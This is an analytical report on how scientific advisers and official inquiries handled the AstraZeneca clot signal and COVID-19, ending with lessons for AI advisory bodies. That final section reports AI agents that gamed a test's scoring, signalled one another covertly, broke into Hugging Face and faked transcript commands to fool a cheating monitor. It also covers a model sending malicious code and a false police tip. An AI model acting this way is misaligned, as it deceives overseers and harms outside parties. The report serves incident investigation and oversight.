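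The balance of benefit and risk for young adults was so close that small changes in the assumptions could reverse it. The MHRA later released slides comparing two analyses from early April. One, apparently AstraZeneca's, used a year of COVID-19 deaths in the European Union, while the MHRA's used the lower number of deaths it expected from a third British wave. Using the higher number makes the vaccine look better. The Winton Centre's comparison left out deaths at home, long illness and the protection that vaccination gives other people, all of which would add to the benefit. It also compared vaccination with going unprotected for 16 weeks, which was the wrong comparison for anyone who could get another vaccine sooner.

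### Why governments decided differently

The signal looked much weaker in Britain than in Germany. In mid-March the UK had five reported cases from over 11 million doses, or about 0.4 per million, while Germany had more than 4 per million. This was probably because British doctors had not yet recognised or reported most of their cases. The UK had also vaccinated mostly older people, but age explains little of the tenfold gap, since the MHRA's final figures put the risk for people under 50 at only about twice the risk for older people.

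A pause was also riskier for Britain than for Denmark. Raine recalled modelling which showed that even a small slowing of Britain's rollout would bring an earlier peak of infections, with more people in hospital and more deaths. Denmark's regulator told the MHRA on 11 March that Denmark, unlike the UK, was using the vaccine in younger people at lower risk from COVID-19. By April Denmark also had a fairly small epidemic, had vaccinated most of its oldest residents and was getting other vaccines. Danish officials expected that stopping the AstraZeneca vaccine would delay the end of the programme only from late July to early August, though this assumed that they could use Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which they soon dropped as well.

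Vaccine supply explains the different age limits in Germany and the UK better than infection levels do. Germany set its limit at 60 and the UK at 30, even though Germany had more infections, which made the vaccine more valuable to its young people. Only about a tenth of Germans had received a first dose, so millions of people over 60 could take the doses that younger people gave up. The UK had already offered a first dose to most people over 50, so a limit of 60 would have left it with vaccine and few people to give it to. According to DocCheck, 2.2 million people under 60 in Germany had already received a first AstraZeneca dose and needed advice on their second.

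Where almost nobody was catching the virus, even fairly old people gained little from immediate vaccination. Australia's advisers therefore also set their age limit at 60, as Medical Xpress (2021) explained in July. The benefits of vaccination would have been greater if Australia had had a severe outbreak like Europe's.

The EMA had to judge one licence for countries in all these situations. It kept the vaccine licensed for all adults and left national authorities to account for their own infection rates and vaccine supplies. On 23 April it published *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*, which compared benefits and harms by age at three levels of infection, from 55 to 886 cases a month per 100,000 people. Governments could use the figures closest to their own infection rates, so they could read the evidence correctly and still set different age limits.

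### What the pauses did to confidence and uptake

SABC News reported that Klaus Cichutek, who led the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, thought it "justified to pause for a moment" to compare the German findings with those from the rest of Europe. Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and health expert for one of Germany's governing parties, called the pause a big mistake because it would damage trust, according to a Reuters report carried by London South East.

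Trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine did fall. YouGov, a polling company, found that the share of Spaniards who considered it safe dropped from 59% in February to 38% after the suspensions. In Germany, 55% now thought it unsafe. In Britain, which never suspended it, 77% still considered it safe. But Germans and Spaniards had also read about deaths in their own countries, so the polls do not show how much of the lost trust was due to the suspensions.

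Doubts about one vaccine did not necessarily spread to the others. In *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), Kim Sønderskov and colleagues surveyed Danes before and after the March pause and found no fall in their willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. By September, more than 80% of Danes over 12 were fully vaccinated. This fits the experiment in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in health authorities, though Danes already trusted their authorities unusually well. In England, which kept using the vaccine, almost 87% of adults had received at least one dose by July. Uptake was therefore high under both approaches, but both countries had other vaccines to offer.

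Poorer countries had fewer alternatives. The Democratic Republic of the Congo postponed its first vaccinations in March 2021 after the European suspensions. It later gave up about 1.3 million of its 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses so that other countries could use them before they expired. Hesitancy and weak health services also contributed to the delay. European governments, however, were weighing the harms of a pause only for their own citizens.

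German appointment records could give a better estimate of how a pause affects vaccination uptake. Researchers could compare people whose appointments fell between 15 and 18 March with people of the same age booked for the week after vaccination resumed, and see how many in each group were vaccinated by the summer. Both groups had heard the same news, but only the first had an appointment cancelled.

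### What later research found

Laboratory scientists found the likely mechanism within weeks. By 24 March, a team led from Greifswald in Germany had closely examined blood from four patients and confirmed the main findings in three more, with about 300 vaccinated people for comparison, according to Universitätsmedizin Greifswald's *FAQ* (2021). The patients had antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. These antibodies activate platelets, which clump into clots, leaving too few platelets in the blood. A similar reaction to heparin, a common blood thinner, was already well known. Doctors therefore had a test for the new condition, a treatment to try and a reason to avoid heparin, but these helped only if doctors knew to look for the condition.

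The cause seems to be the modified adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses, that the vaccine uses to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also uses an adenovirus, and it caused the same condition. In 2023 researchers described the same kind of antibodies and clots in patients who had an ordinary adenovirus infection and no recent vaccination. A survey of German hospitals, reported in Heilpraxisnet's *Neue Datenlage*, also supports this explanation. It confirmed 53 clots, strokes and bleeds in the brain after 4.6 million AstraZeneca doses, and nine after 16.2 million doses of Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine, which contains no virus. The rate was about 20 times as high after AstraZeneca's vaccine, though doctors may have detected more of those cases because they were looking for them.

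The clots turned out to be more common than first estimated, though still very rare. The MHRA's estimate rose from about four per million first doses on 7 April 2021 to 15.9 per million by November 2022. The later estimate was 21.8 per million for people aged 18 to 49 and 11.3 for those aged 50 and over.

Scandinavian researchers avoided the problem of missing reports by using national health registers, which record hospital diagnoses whether or not a doctor suspects that a vaccine was the cause. Anton Pottegård and colleagues (2021) followed about 281,000 people under 66 in Denmark and Norway who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. They found seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain and had expected 0.3, an excess of about 2.5 cases per 100,000 people. The UK's records were harder to combine. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett concluded in April 2026 that safety concerns had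 been detected quickly, but recommended that regulators get up-to-date patient data from all four nations.

### Which decisions still look sound

The Winton Centre's figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm from pausing vaccination. Among 100,000 people in their sixties, vaccination prevented 14.1 intensive care admissions in 16 weeks, or about 0.9 a week. Delaying their doses by a week therefore did more harm than the 0.2 serious harms expected from the vaccine. Among the same number of people in their twenties, a week's delay led to about 0.05 extra admissions, compared with 1.1 serious harms expected from the vaccine. A fairly likely link between the vaccine and the clots was therefore enough to justify a pause for young adults, but pausing doses for older people was a mistake even if the link was certain.

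By this standard, Germany's pause was half right. All seven patients were between about 20 and 50, so the government could have stopped vaccinating younger adults and continued with older people. It soon corrected this, and the age limit it set on 30 March still looks like a good decision. Medical Xpress reported that Germany had counted 31 suspected brain clots and nine deaths after 2.8 million doses by early April. The limit kept the vaccine for the people who gained most from it, and the government could set it without knowing the mechanism or the exact rate of the clots. A limit of 50 might have been even better, since people in their fifties had much to gain from the vaccine if they would otherwise have waited weeks for another.

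Denmark had weaker evidence when it paused use of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March, with one death at home and a few cases abroad. The pause was still reasonable, because it did little harm in a country with few infections. Its decision in April to stop using the vaccine permanently was also sound for Denmark, but would have been a bad one for Britain in February, or for any country without another vaccine.

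The UK was right to keep giving the vaccine to older people, even given the higher clot rate discovered later, because for people in their fifties the benefit would have far exceeded even three times the harm in the Winton Centre's table. But the UK was too slow to protect younger adults. The EMA's finding of 12 brain clots where 1.35 were expected was available from 18 March, yet the UK took another 20 days to recommend a different vaccine for people under 30. An earlier age limit would have used few doses of other vaccines, because most people then being vaccinated were over 50. In early April officials also agreed to wait until after the Easter weekend to publish a statement, although the Commission had heard on 1 April that the number of possible or stronger cases had reached 62. On 7 May, with more reports of clots and fewer infections, the JCVI raised the age limit to 40. The Winton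 Centre's table had already suggested a reason for this change, since doubling the harm and halving the benefit for people in their thirties would have made the two roughly equal.

The EMA was right to keep the licence, since withdrawing it would have denied the vaccine to people in their seventies in countries with severe outbreaks. Its advice on age was less useful. On 18 March it reported an excess of clots in people under 50 and no similar excess in older people, yet on 31 March it said it had identified no specific risk factor such as age. It may have been waiting to rule out that younger people had simply received more of the doses. But it didn't publish its comparison of benefits and harms by age until 23 April, after Germany and the UK had set age limits. A rough comparison with wide uncertainty ranges, published in March, would have reached health ministers while they were still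 deciding whom to vaccinate.

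## What official inquiries concluded about national advisory systems

Governments and parliaments set up inquiries to judge whether their countries' systems of scientific advice had worked. This is much harder to judge than the decisions on the AstraZeneca vaccine, which regulators could check against hospital records within a year or two. In the UK, two inquiries disagreed about SAGE. In 2021 MPs blamed the slow initial response on groupthink among scientists and ministers, while Hallett concluded in 2025 that SAGE had worked well but that the government had briefed it badly.

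### What an inquiry can establish

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. For its report on political decisions and scientific advice, it heard 166 witnesses in person. By then it had published more than 7,000 documents and cost nearly £200 million, as Pym and BBC colleagues reported.

The best of this evidence dates from before anyone knew how events would turn out. On 4 May 2020, for example, Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" at a meeting about schools. The notes are one tired man's opinion, but he could not have shaped them to suit a later inquiry. Oral evidence is weaker because witnesses spoke three or four years after the events and knew what critics had said.

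New Zealand's royal commission cancelled a public hearing in the second phase of its inquiry in August 2025 after Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister, and three of her ministers declined to testify in public. They had already answered questions in private.

Inquiries also lack a comparison case for advisory systems. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication day, Hallett pointed out that she could compare how four governments had responded to the same emergency. That comparison helps in judging when each should have imposed restrictions, but it helps less in judging SAGE, because all four relied on it in the first months. Other countries had different committees, but they also had different populations and hospitals, and the virus reached them at different times. An inquiry can therefore establish what advisers knew and when they told ministers, but not how many lives a better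 committee would have saved.

### The MPs' charge of groupthink

Parliament reported first, in the House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees' *Coronavirus* (2021), which covered testing, care homes and vaccines as well as advice, mostly in England. The committees drew on more than 50 witnesses and 400 written submissions, and their 22 members, from three parties, agreed the report unanimously, according to Lancaster University's *Evidence to Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee*. One of the two chairs, Jeremy Hunt, had been health secretary from 2012 to 2018, when the government was preparing mainly for influenza. He therefore had a stake in who was blamed, although the report plainly criticised those preparations.

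The MPs found that in the first three months ministers accepted and carried out the official advice. Scientists and ministers both believed that the UK could slow the virus but not stop it. They had few tests and no firm prospect of a vaccine, and many of them thought the public would not tolerate a long lockdown. The MPs called this approach fatalistic. Several countries in East and South East Asia had set out to stop the virus, and the MPs thought the UK should have considered doing the same. In their view, the consensus between advisers and government indicated "a degree of groupthink".

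Consensus alone is poor evidence of groupthink, since people also agree when the evidence is good. Untested shared assumptions are a better sign, and the MPs had a stronger case there. Nobody had measured how long the British public would put up with a lockdown, yet doubts about whether one was acceptable helped delay SPI-M-O's modelling of it. The MPs also noted that the strategy changed in March because hospitals might be overwhelmed, not because anyone had decided to learn from countries that were doing better.

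*Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, a 2021 report by two House of Commons committees, traced the UK's early mistakes in handling COVID-19 to the design of its scientific advisory system, which lacked international members and any structured way of challenging advice. It also faulted ministers, who in a democracy are supposed to question advice before they act on it. The committees did not blame the advisory system for the government's decisions in autumn 2020, because by then the government was rejecting advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). They doubted that anyone could know whether a short lockdown that autumn would have prevented the second long one, since the more infectious Alpha variant might already have been spreading.

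Independent SAGE welcomed the House of Commons report, writing in its *Statement On The House Of Commons Report* that concerns like those it raised were the reason the group had formed. Research Professional News' *Parliamentarians detail failings of scientific advice, but some scientists highlight “glaring” omissions* reported that some researchers objected to gaps in the report. Julian Tang, a virologist at the University of Leicester, told the Science Media Centre (2021) that the report described the early failures accurately, but that the later successes it praised, such as the vaccine, were irrelevant to those failures.

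Keep Our NHS Public, a campaign group, complained that the MPs blamed public health bodies more than the government and let Johnson off almost entirely. This is partly fair. The MPs did say that ministers should have questioned the advice, but blaming "groupthink" spreads responsibility so widely that no particular person has to answer for it.

### Hallett's verdict on SAGE

Four years later, Hallett wrote that SAGE "did work well" and needed no fundamental change, but she criticised how it recruited members, received questions and learned what happened to its advice.

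Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of participants with SAGE's secretariat, and had no systematic way to ensure it was diverse. SPI-B, the behavioural group, had no time to search widely. Lucy Yardley, its co-chair, said that only people who could free up substantial time from their jobs and homes could contribute much. That must have ruled out many younger researchers and people with small children.

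As a result, SAGE was strong on infectious disease but weak on almost everything else a lockdown affects. It had no formal way to assess harm to education or mental health. The MPs had already found that, until SAGE set up a social care working group in May 2020, it either had too few people who knew the sector or gave it too little weight. By then, the virus had been killing care home residents for weeks. Scotland's equivalent group had no experts in ethics or health economics.

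Whitty warned against inviting every possible group, because SAGE would become "impossibly large" and its members would have less chance to argue. Hallett agreed that this was a danger and proposed a register of experts, which the government would fill through open calls before an emergency. Organisers could then choose from a wider pool without making meetings bigger, and could replace tired members in a long crisis.

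The specialists SAGE did have often worked separately. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, described its links with the behavioural group as "non-existent initially". The modellers needed behavioural scientists' advice because the effect of a lockdown depends on how many people obey it. Models typically treated people's behaviour as constant unless the government imposed a new measure, although in practice it changed a great deal. Modellers, doctors and behavioural scientists again worked separately during the mpox outbreak of 2022, so the rush in early 2020 was not the only cause.

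Advisers also needed to know what the government wanted to achieve. In Wales, Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was and was told it was essentially to reduce harm. That answer doesn't help a modeller decide whether to study school closures as a way to prevent infections, because closing schools and keeping them open both cause harm.

The advisers also did not learn what happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". Vallance and Whitty had a good reason to be discreet, since scientists who know what ministers want to hear may start to say it. But Vallance accepted that they could have told the sub-groups more. If officials explain a decision after ministers have made it, the scientists can improve their next paper with much less risk of political pressure.

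Ministers often struggled with the advice. Helen MacNamara, then the second most senior official in the Cabinet Office, said many of them lacked confidence with technical material. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, recalled politicians asking questions that no model could answer. Hallett wants governments to prepare a short course on the main scientific concepts and give it to ministers when an emergency begins. Ministers would do better to take it on appointment, because an epidemic that doubles every three days leaves little time for training.

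The smaller governments depended on very few people. SAGE invited the Welsh Government's general scientific adviser, but he did not attend because health was outside his remit, and no one from the Welsh Government attended until 11 February 2020. In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, was ill from mid-February until 23 March. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers until he set up an advisory group on 27 April, five weeks after the first lockdown began.

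Hallett was more worried about economic advice than about any of these problems. The Inquiry's summary, reposted by Owl, found little sign that any of the four governments gave its decision-makers substantial economic modelling. Better scientific advice from SAGE could not have made up for that, because ministers would still have known too little about the economic effects of their options.

UnHerd (2025), an opinion website, made the same complaint about Hallett. It called her failure to consider published cost-benefit studies of lockdowns "inexcusable". It also said she contradicted herself by denying that she advocated lockdowns while regretting that one had not come sooner. The two positions are consistent, because Hallett thought that earlier, milder measures might have avoided a lockdown, and that once that chance had gone, a week's delay made things worse. The complaint about the missing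 studies is stronger. Their results depend heavily on how much people would have stayed at home without an order, but an inquiry that criticises ministers for neglecting costs should have discussed the studies. Hallett may still do so in her report on the economic response, for which hearings began in November 2025.

### Whether the advice or its use was at fault

The MPs and Hallett disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both wanted a wider range of experts and more challenge, and Hallett also named groupthink as a danger. They differ mainly over how well the system worked in the weeks before 16 March 2020, and here the MPs are more convincing. Hallett herself criticised Whitty's reluctance to abandon containment, and the advisers were also late to model a lockdown and assumed a doubling time that was too long. Even if poor data and vague instructions explain many of these mistakes,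 it is hard to see how the system was working well at that point.

The evidence supports Hallett for the period from mid-March 2020 onwards. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four governments then received "clear and compelling advice" to lock down. After that, ministers often knowingly took risks. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite a warning that this was high-risk. That October, Northern Ireland's ministers chose a four-week lockdown although their advisers had advised six weeks. Hallett also blamed a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of the UK government. Pym and colleagues reported that she thought this culture had affected the quality of both advice and decisions.

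### Sweden and Norway

Sweden's government appointed its Corona Commission in June 2020 under Mats Melin, a former president of the country's Supreme Administrative Court. In its final report in February 2022, the commission approved of Sweden's choice to rely mainly on voluntary measures but thought the country should have taken stricter measures in February and March 2020.

The Swedish commission's main criticism of the advice was that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency. The agency's director-general was ultimately responsible for its assessments, and the commission thought that leaving this to one person was a poor arrangement for a serious crisis. Swedish agencies are unusually independent of ministers, which protects their experts from the kind of interference seen at the CDC but also makes it easy for ministers to leave political decisions to them.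 Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was still among the lowest in Europe, so a country can do fairly well with a weak advisory system, and its death toll is a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

Norway's commission, which reported in 2021 and 2022, judged the country's response good overall but found that the government had been badly prepared. On 12 March 2020 the Directorate of Health, an agency, ordered the most far-reaching restrictions Norway had seen in peacetime. The commission concluded that under the constitution the government should have made this decision itself, though it did not object to the restrictions.

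### Australia, New Zealand and the United States

Australia's inquiry, which reported in October 2024, had a narrower remit. Its three-member panel examined the federal government but not decisions the states made alone, although the states had imposed the lockdowns and closed their borders to one another. The opposition criticised this omission. The panel also lacked a royal commission's power to compel witnesses. It found that governments had lost public trust partly because they did not explain the evidence behind their decisions, and it recommended a permanent national centre for disease control.

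The first phase of New Zealand's royal commission reported a month later. It found that the elimination policy had served the country well at first, but that the government had planned too little for what would follow. The people who might have done that planning were busy with the daily response. The UK had the same problem in the summer of 2020, when none of its four governments gave enough thought to a second wave.

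In the United States, the findings depended on which party was investigating. The House subcommittee documented political interference at the CDC while it had a Democratic majority. After Republicans won the House, they turned the subcommittee to other questions and released its final report in December 2024. They accused health officials of presenting weak evidence as settled. Their best example was the rule to stay six feet apart, which Anthony Fauci told investigators "sort of just appeared". Democratic members rejected many of the majority's conclusions and published their own report.

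Both American accusations can be true. Politicians rewrote some of the CDC's advice, and officials gave some advice with more confidence than the evidence allowed. But each congressional majority looked mainly for the fault that would embarrass its opponents. A judge-led inquiry like Hallett's, or a panel that several parties appoint together, is more likely to look for both faults.

### Where the inquiries agree and conflict

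Inquiries into otherwise very different systems most often found that leaders relied on too narrow a source of advice: one agency in Sweden, one department in Northern Ireland, and in London a committee made up largely of infectious disease specialists. Another common finding was that ministers did not question the advice enough. The inquiries reached these findings separately, but inquiry members may be inclined to recommend more consultation whatever the evidence, because it is hard to object to.

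The Scandinavian commissions wanted ministers to take more of the decisions, while the Democrats in Congress wanted politicians to interfere less. These demands are compatible if politicians openly make the decisions without interfering with the experts' findings.

The inquiries disagreed about lockdowns. Hallett thought that by late March 2020 the UK had no acceptable alternative to one, while the Swedish commission thought its country was right not to impose one. The Republican majority in Congress thought lockdowns had done great harm. No inquiry could settle the question, because none could observe its own country taking the other course. But Hallett and the Swedish commission agreed that governments should have acted earlier.

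### What governments have changed

The UK Government accepted most of Hallett's advice on SAGE in March 2026, though with reservations. GO-Science already kept a register of experts and promised to revise its selection process during 2026. It described open calls for applicants as only a longer-term ambition, because it might receive more applications than it could assess. Without open calls, however, the register will tend to fill with scientists officials already know, which was Hallett's complaint. GO-Science is considering calls limited to a single field, which would be an easy way to start.

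Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will each be able to send their chief scientific adviser to SAGE from the first meeting of an emergency. The advisers will attend as observers unless the Government Chief Scientific Adviser makes them full participants. Attendance from the start would have prevented the confusion over the Welsh invitation. But observers may only ask questions, so an adviser who thinks SAGE has misread the situation in Belfast could not say so unless made a full participant. The government also plans to revise advisers' terms by 2027. In an earlier reply to Hallett, it proposed letting advisory groups set their own agendas and hear back from officials, which should help with the lack of feedback that Rubin called a black hole.

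Outside SAGE, the UK government rewrote its crisis manual, the Amber Book, in April 2025. In a major emergency, ministers will now normally work through two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. The government adopted a very similar arrangement in 2020, but not until May. Australia's Centre for Disease Control opened in January 2026.

None of these changes shows whether a future committee would question its own assumptions, but the UK could test this before the next pandemic. In the autumn of 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation so far, and Hallett has recommended a similar exercise at least every three years. In the next one, GO-Science could give the same early data to two panels working separately, one chosen in the usual way and one recruited through an open call. If both panels overlook the same options, wider recruitment will not be enough,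 and SAGE will need someone whose job is to argue against the committee's prevailing view.

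## What AI bodies can take from this when a capability jumps or an incident breaks

Advisers on H1N1 and COVID-19 could draw on decades of research into earlier epidemics. Advisers on artificial intelligence (AI) have a much shorter record, and the technology changes within months. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, the UN's scientific panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need reliable evidence before they make rules, but gathering it takes time. The problem became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

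### The main advisory bodies in late 2026

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Its writers review existing research. The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists a secretariat hosted by Britain's AI Safety Institute.

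The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one report a year that synthesises existing research, and allows the panel to add briefs "as it deems necessary". The panel can therefore examine an incident without a government request, but there is hardly any research to synthesise in the first days afterwards.

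The European Union has gone furthest in giving its experts a way to obtain companies' data. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 scientists. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a "qualified alert", with reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The AI Office can then demand documents or test the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

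The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests companies' most capable models. Its staff can run experiments, so it could probably answer a minister's question sooner than the international panels. But its tests can cause incidents. In July 2026 an Anthropic model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project, as the Institute explained in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). An institute whose test caused an incident has a stake in the findings, so someone else should lead the investigation.

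| Body | Who can start an assessment | Speed | What it can demand from companies | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers | About one edition a year, with short updates | Nothing | The whole report |
| UN panel | The panel | Brief on the Hugging Face break-in 70 days after it ended | Nothing | An annual report, and briefs if it chooses |
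| EU panel | The panel, by qualified alert, or the AI Office | Special meeting 88 days after the break-in ended | Nothing directly, but it can ask the Commission to demand information | Members' names and interests; members sign a confidentiality declaration |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government or the Institute | Varies | Nothing; companies cooperate voluntarily | What it chooses |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

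The fullest outside account came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rather than from any of these bodies. METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The test's designers had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked.

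- 8 July 2026: an agent set up the main message board.
- 11 July: the attack on Hugging Face began.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.
- 29 July: METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of an investigation, and the investigators arrived that evening.
- 26 August: METR and OpenAI published separate reports.
- 21 September: the UN panel published its brief.
- 9 October: the EU panel held a special meeting on this and similar incidents.

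OpenAI held most of the evidence, and only OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Hugging Face had its own records and published a timeline, which gave outsiders one source that OpenAI did not control.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, it supplied 1,196 chosen by a simpler and broader rule. The investigators estimate that their final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, or run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model.

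OpenAI and METR had also agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what the company planned to change. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

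More than a thousand transcripts, some millions of words long, were too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. The investigators wrote two versions before they had the full data. If METR published these, or listed the conclusions that changed, future panels might have some idea how far to trust an answer given after two days.

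*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Three months after the break-in, the EU's AI Office, the regulator with the strongest powers, was still collecting basic facts. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after 9 October, with help from the panel. It asked for all cases in which models had escaped containment and whether any had affected the EU.

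### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but other incidents have no victim who can see them happening. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

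Anthropic considered the impact of these actions minimal, and one spam message did little damage. The delay in discovering them is more worrying than the harm, because discovery depended on a company searching its own records. Known incidents probably overrepresent those that hurt someone able to complain, just as the first Mexican figures on H1N1 came from people ill enough to be in hospital.

### Where AI differs from a pandemic

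In April 2009, laboratories in two countries could compare samples of the H1N1 virus because each had its own. Nobody outside OpenAI could make such a comparison with its main model. Many pandemic disputes were about who should interpret evidence that several groups already had, while in AI the first difficulty is getting the evidence.

AI agents can also tamper with the evidence about themselves. The agents in July believed a program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they might have missed more successful ones.

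The attack began less than three days after the first message on the main board and ended two days later, so even a committee as fast as SAGE would have met too late to stop it. A company has to rely on its own monitoring to stop an attack this fast. Outside advice could still have helped. The agents went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, and a warning on 13 July might have limited that damage. Other companies could also have checked whether their agents shared a similar store of packages.

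Finally, AI has no routine surveillance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody can say whether 44 is a lot because AI researchers, unlike the regulators who assessed the AstraZeneca clots, know neither the normal rate of such incidents nor how many agents are at work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone.

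Public databases do not fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles into incidents and hazards. Its *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, classes a warning by EU officials as a hazard. A count based on news articles rises when journalists become interested. Companies could provide much better data by reporting each month how many agent runs they carried out and how many broke containment, using a shared definition.

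### Agreed advice when experts read the evidence differently

None of the international AI panels has yet had to advise within days, so any lesson from the pandemics is an inference. One of the safer inferences is that panels should report their disagreements. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wanted the report to set out competing views and say how strong the evidence was for each. Hallett made much the same complaint about SAGE's minutes. Recording this would take an AI panel as little effort as it would have taken SAGE.

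In its brief on the break-in, the panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of human control is. This is sensible because there is no background rate to work from. But a panel can still say how confident it is in narrower claims, such as the claim that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Experts disagree about what the break-in means. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject that explanation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach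 it and weak rules, so the system took harmful shortcuts and "did exactly what it was built to do". They think the law should hold the company liable, and that talk of agents' motives distracts from that.

METR's findings support part of each account. The agents could communicate only because OpenAI had let them share a package store that was not designed to keep users apart, which was a failure of ordinary security. But the agents were instructed to use a particular flaw in the target software and went to great lengths to get around that instruction, so it is hard to say they did exactly what the company built them to do.

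Researchers could narrow the disagreement by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the test, giving some solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and comparing how often each group broke the rules. If only the agents with impossible tasks did so, the design of the test would explain much more of the behaviour. METR has asked for this kind of access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Until someone has it, a panel should publish both readings. OpenAI needed to isolate its agents properly whichever reading is right.

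### Experts who depend on AI companies

Four of the UN panel's 40 members mainly work for big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They compared it with medicine, where the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of declarations and WHO discloses interests before meetings. The EU's AI panel already publishes its members' declarations, so the UN panel has no obvious reason not to.

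Banning current employees of AI companies would remove a tenth of the UN panel, which could probably manage without them. The Oxford Martin AIGI's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* went further, recommending a core committee with no direct ties to industry or government and at most three industry-linked experts in each working group. Excluding company employees is harder when the advice concerns a new model, because the people who built it understand it best. Mintzes's rule for drug guidelines would suit this case, since the company's researchers could give evidence but not write the advice.

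AI advisers should declare whose models and data they depend on, as well as who pays them. Medical disclosure forms mostly cover money, which would leave out important dependencies in AI. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and needs companies to let it in again. Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Wijk also sits on the EU panel, which is now helping to question OpenAI. That is no reason to exclude him, since few people know the case as well.

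### Alarm levels tied to cheap actions

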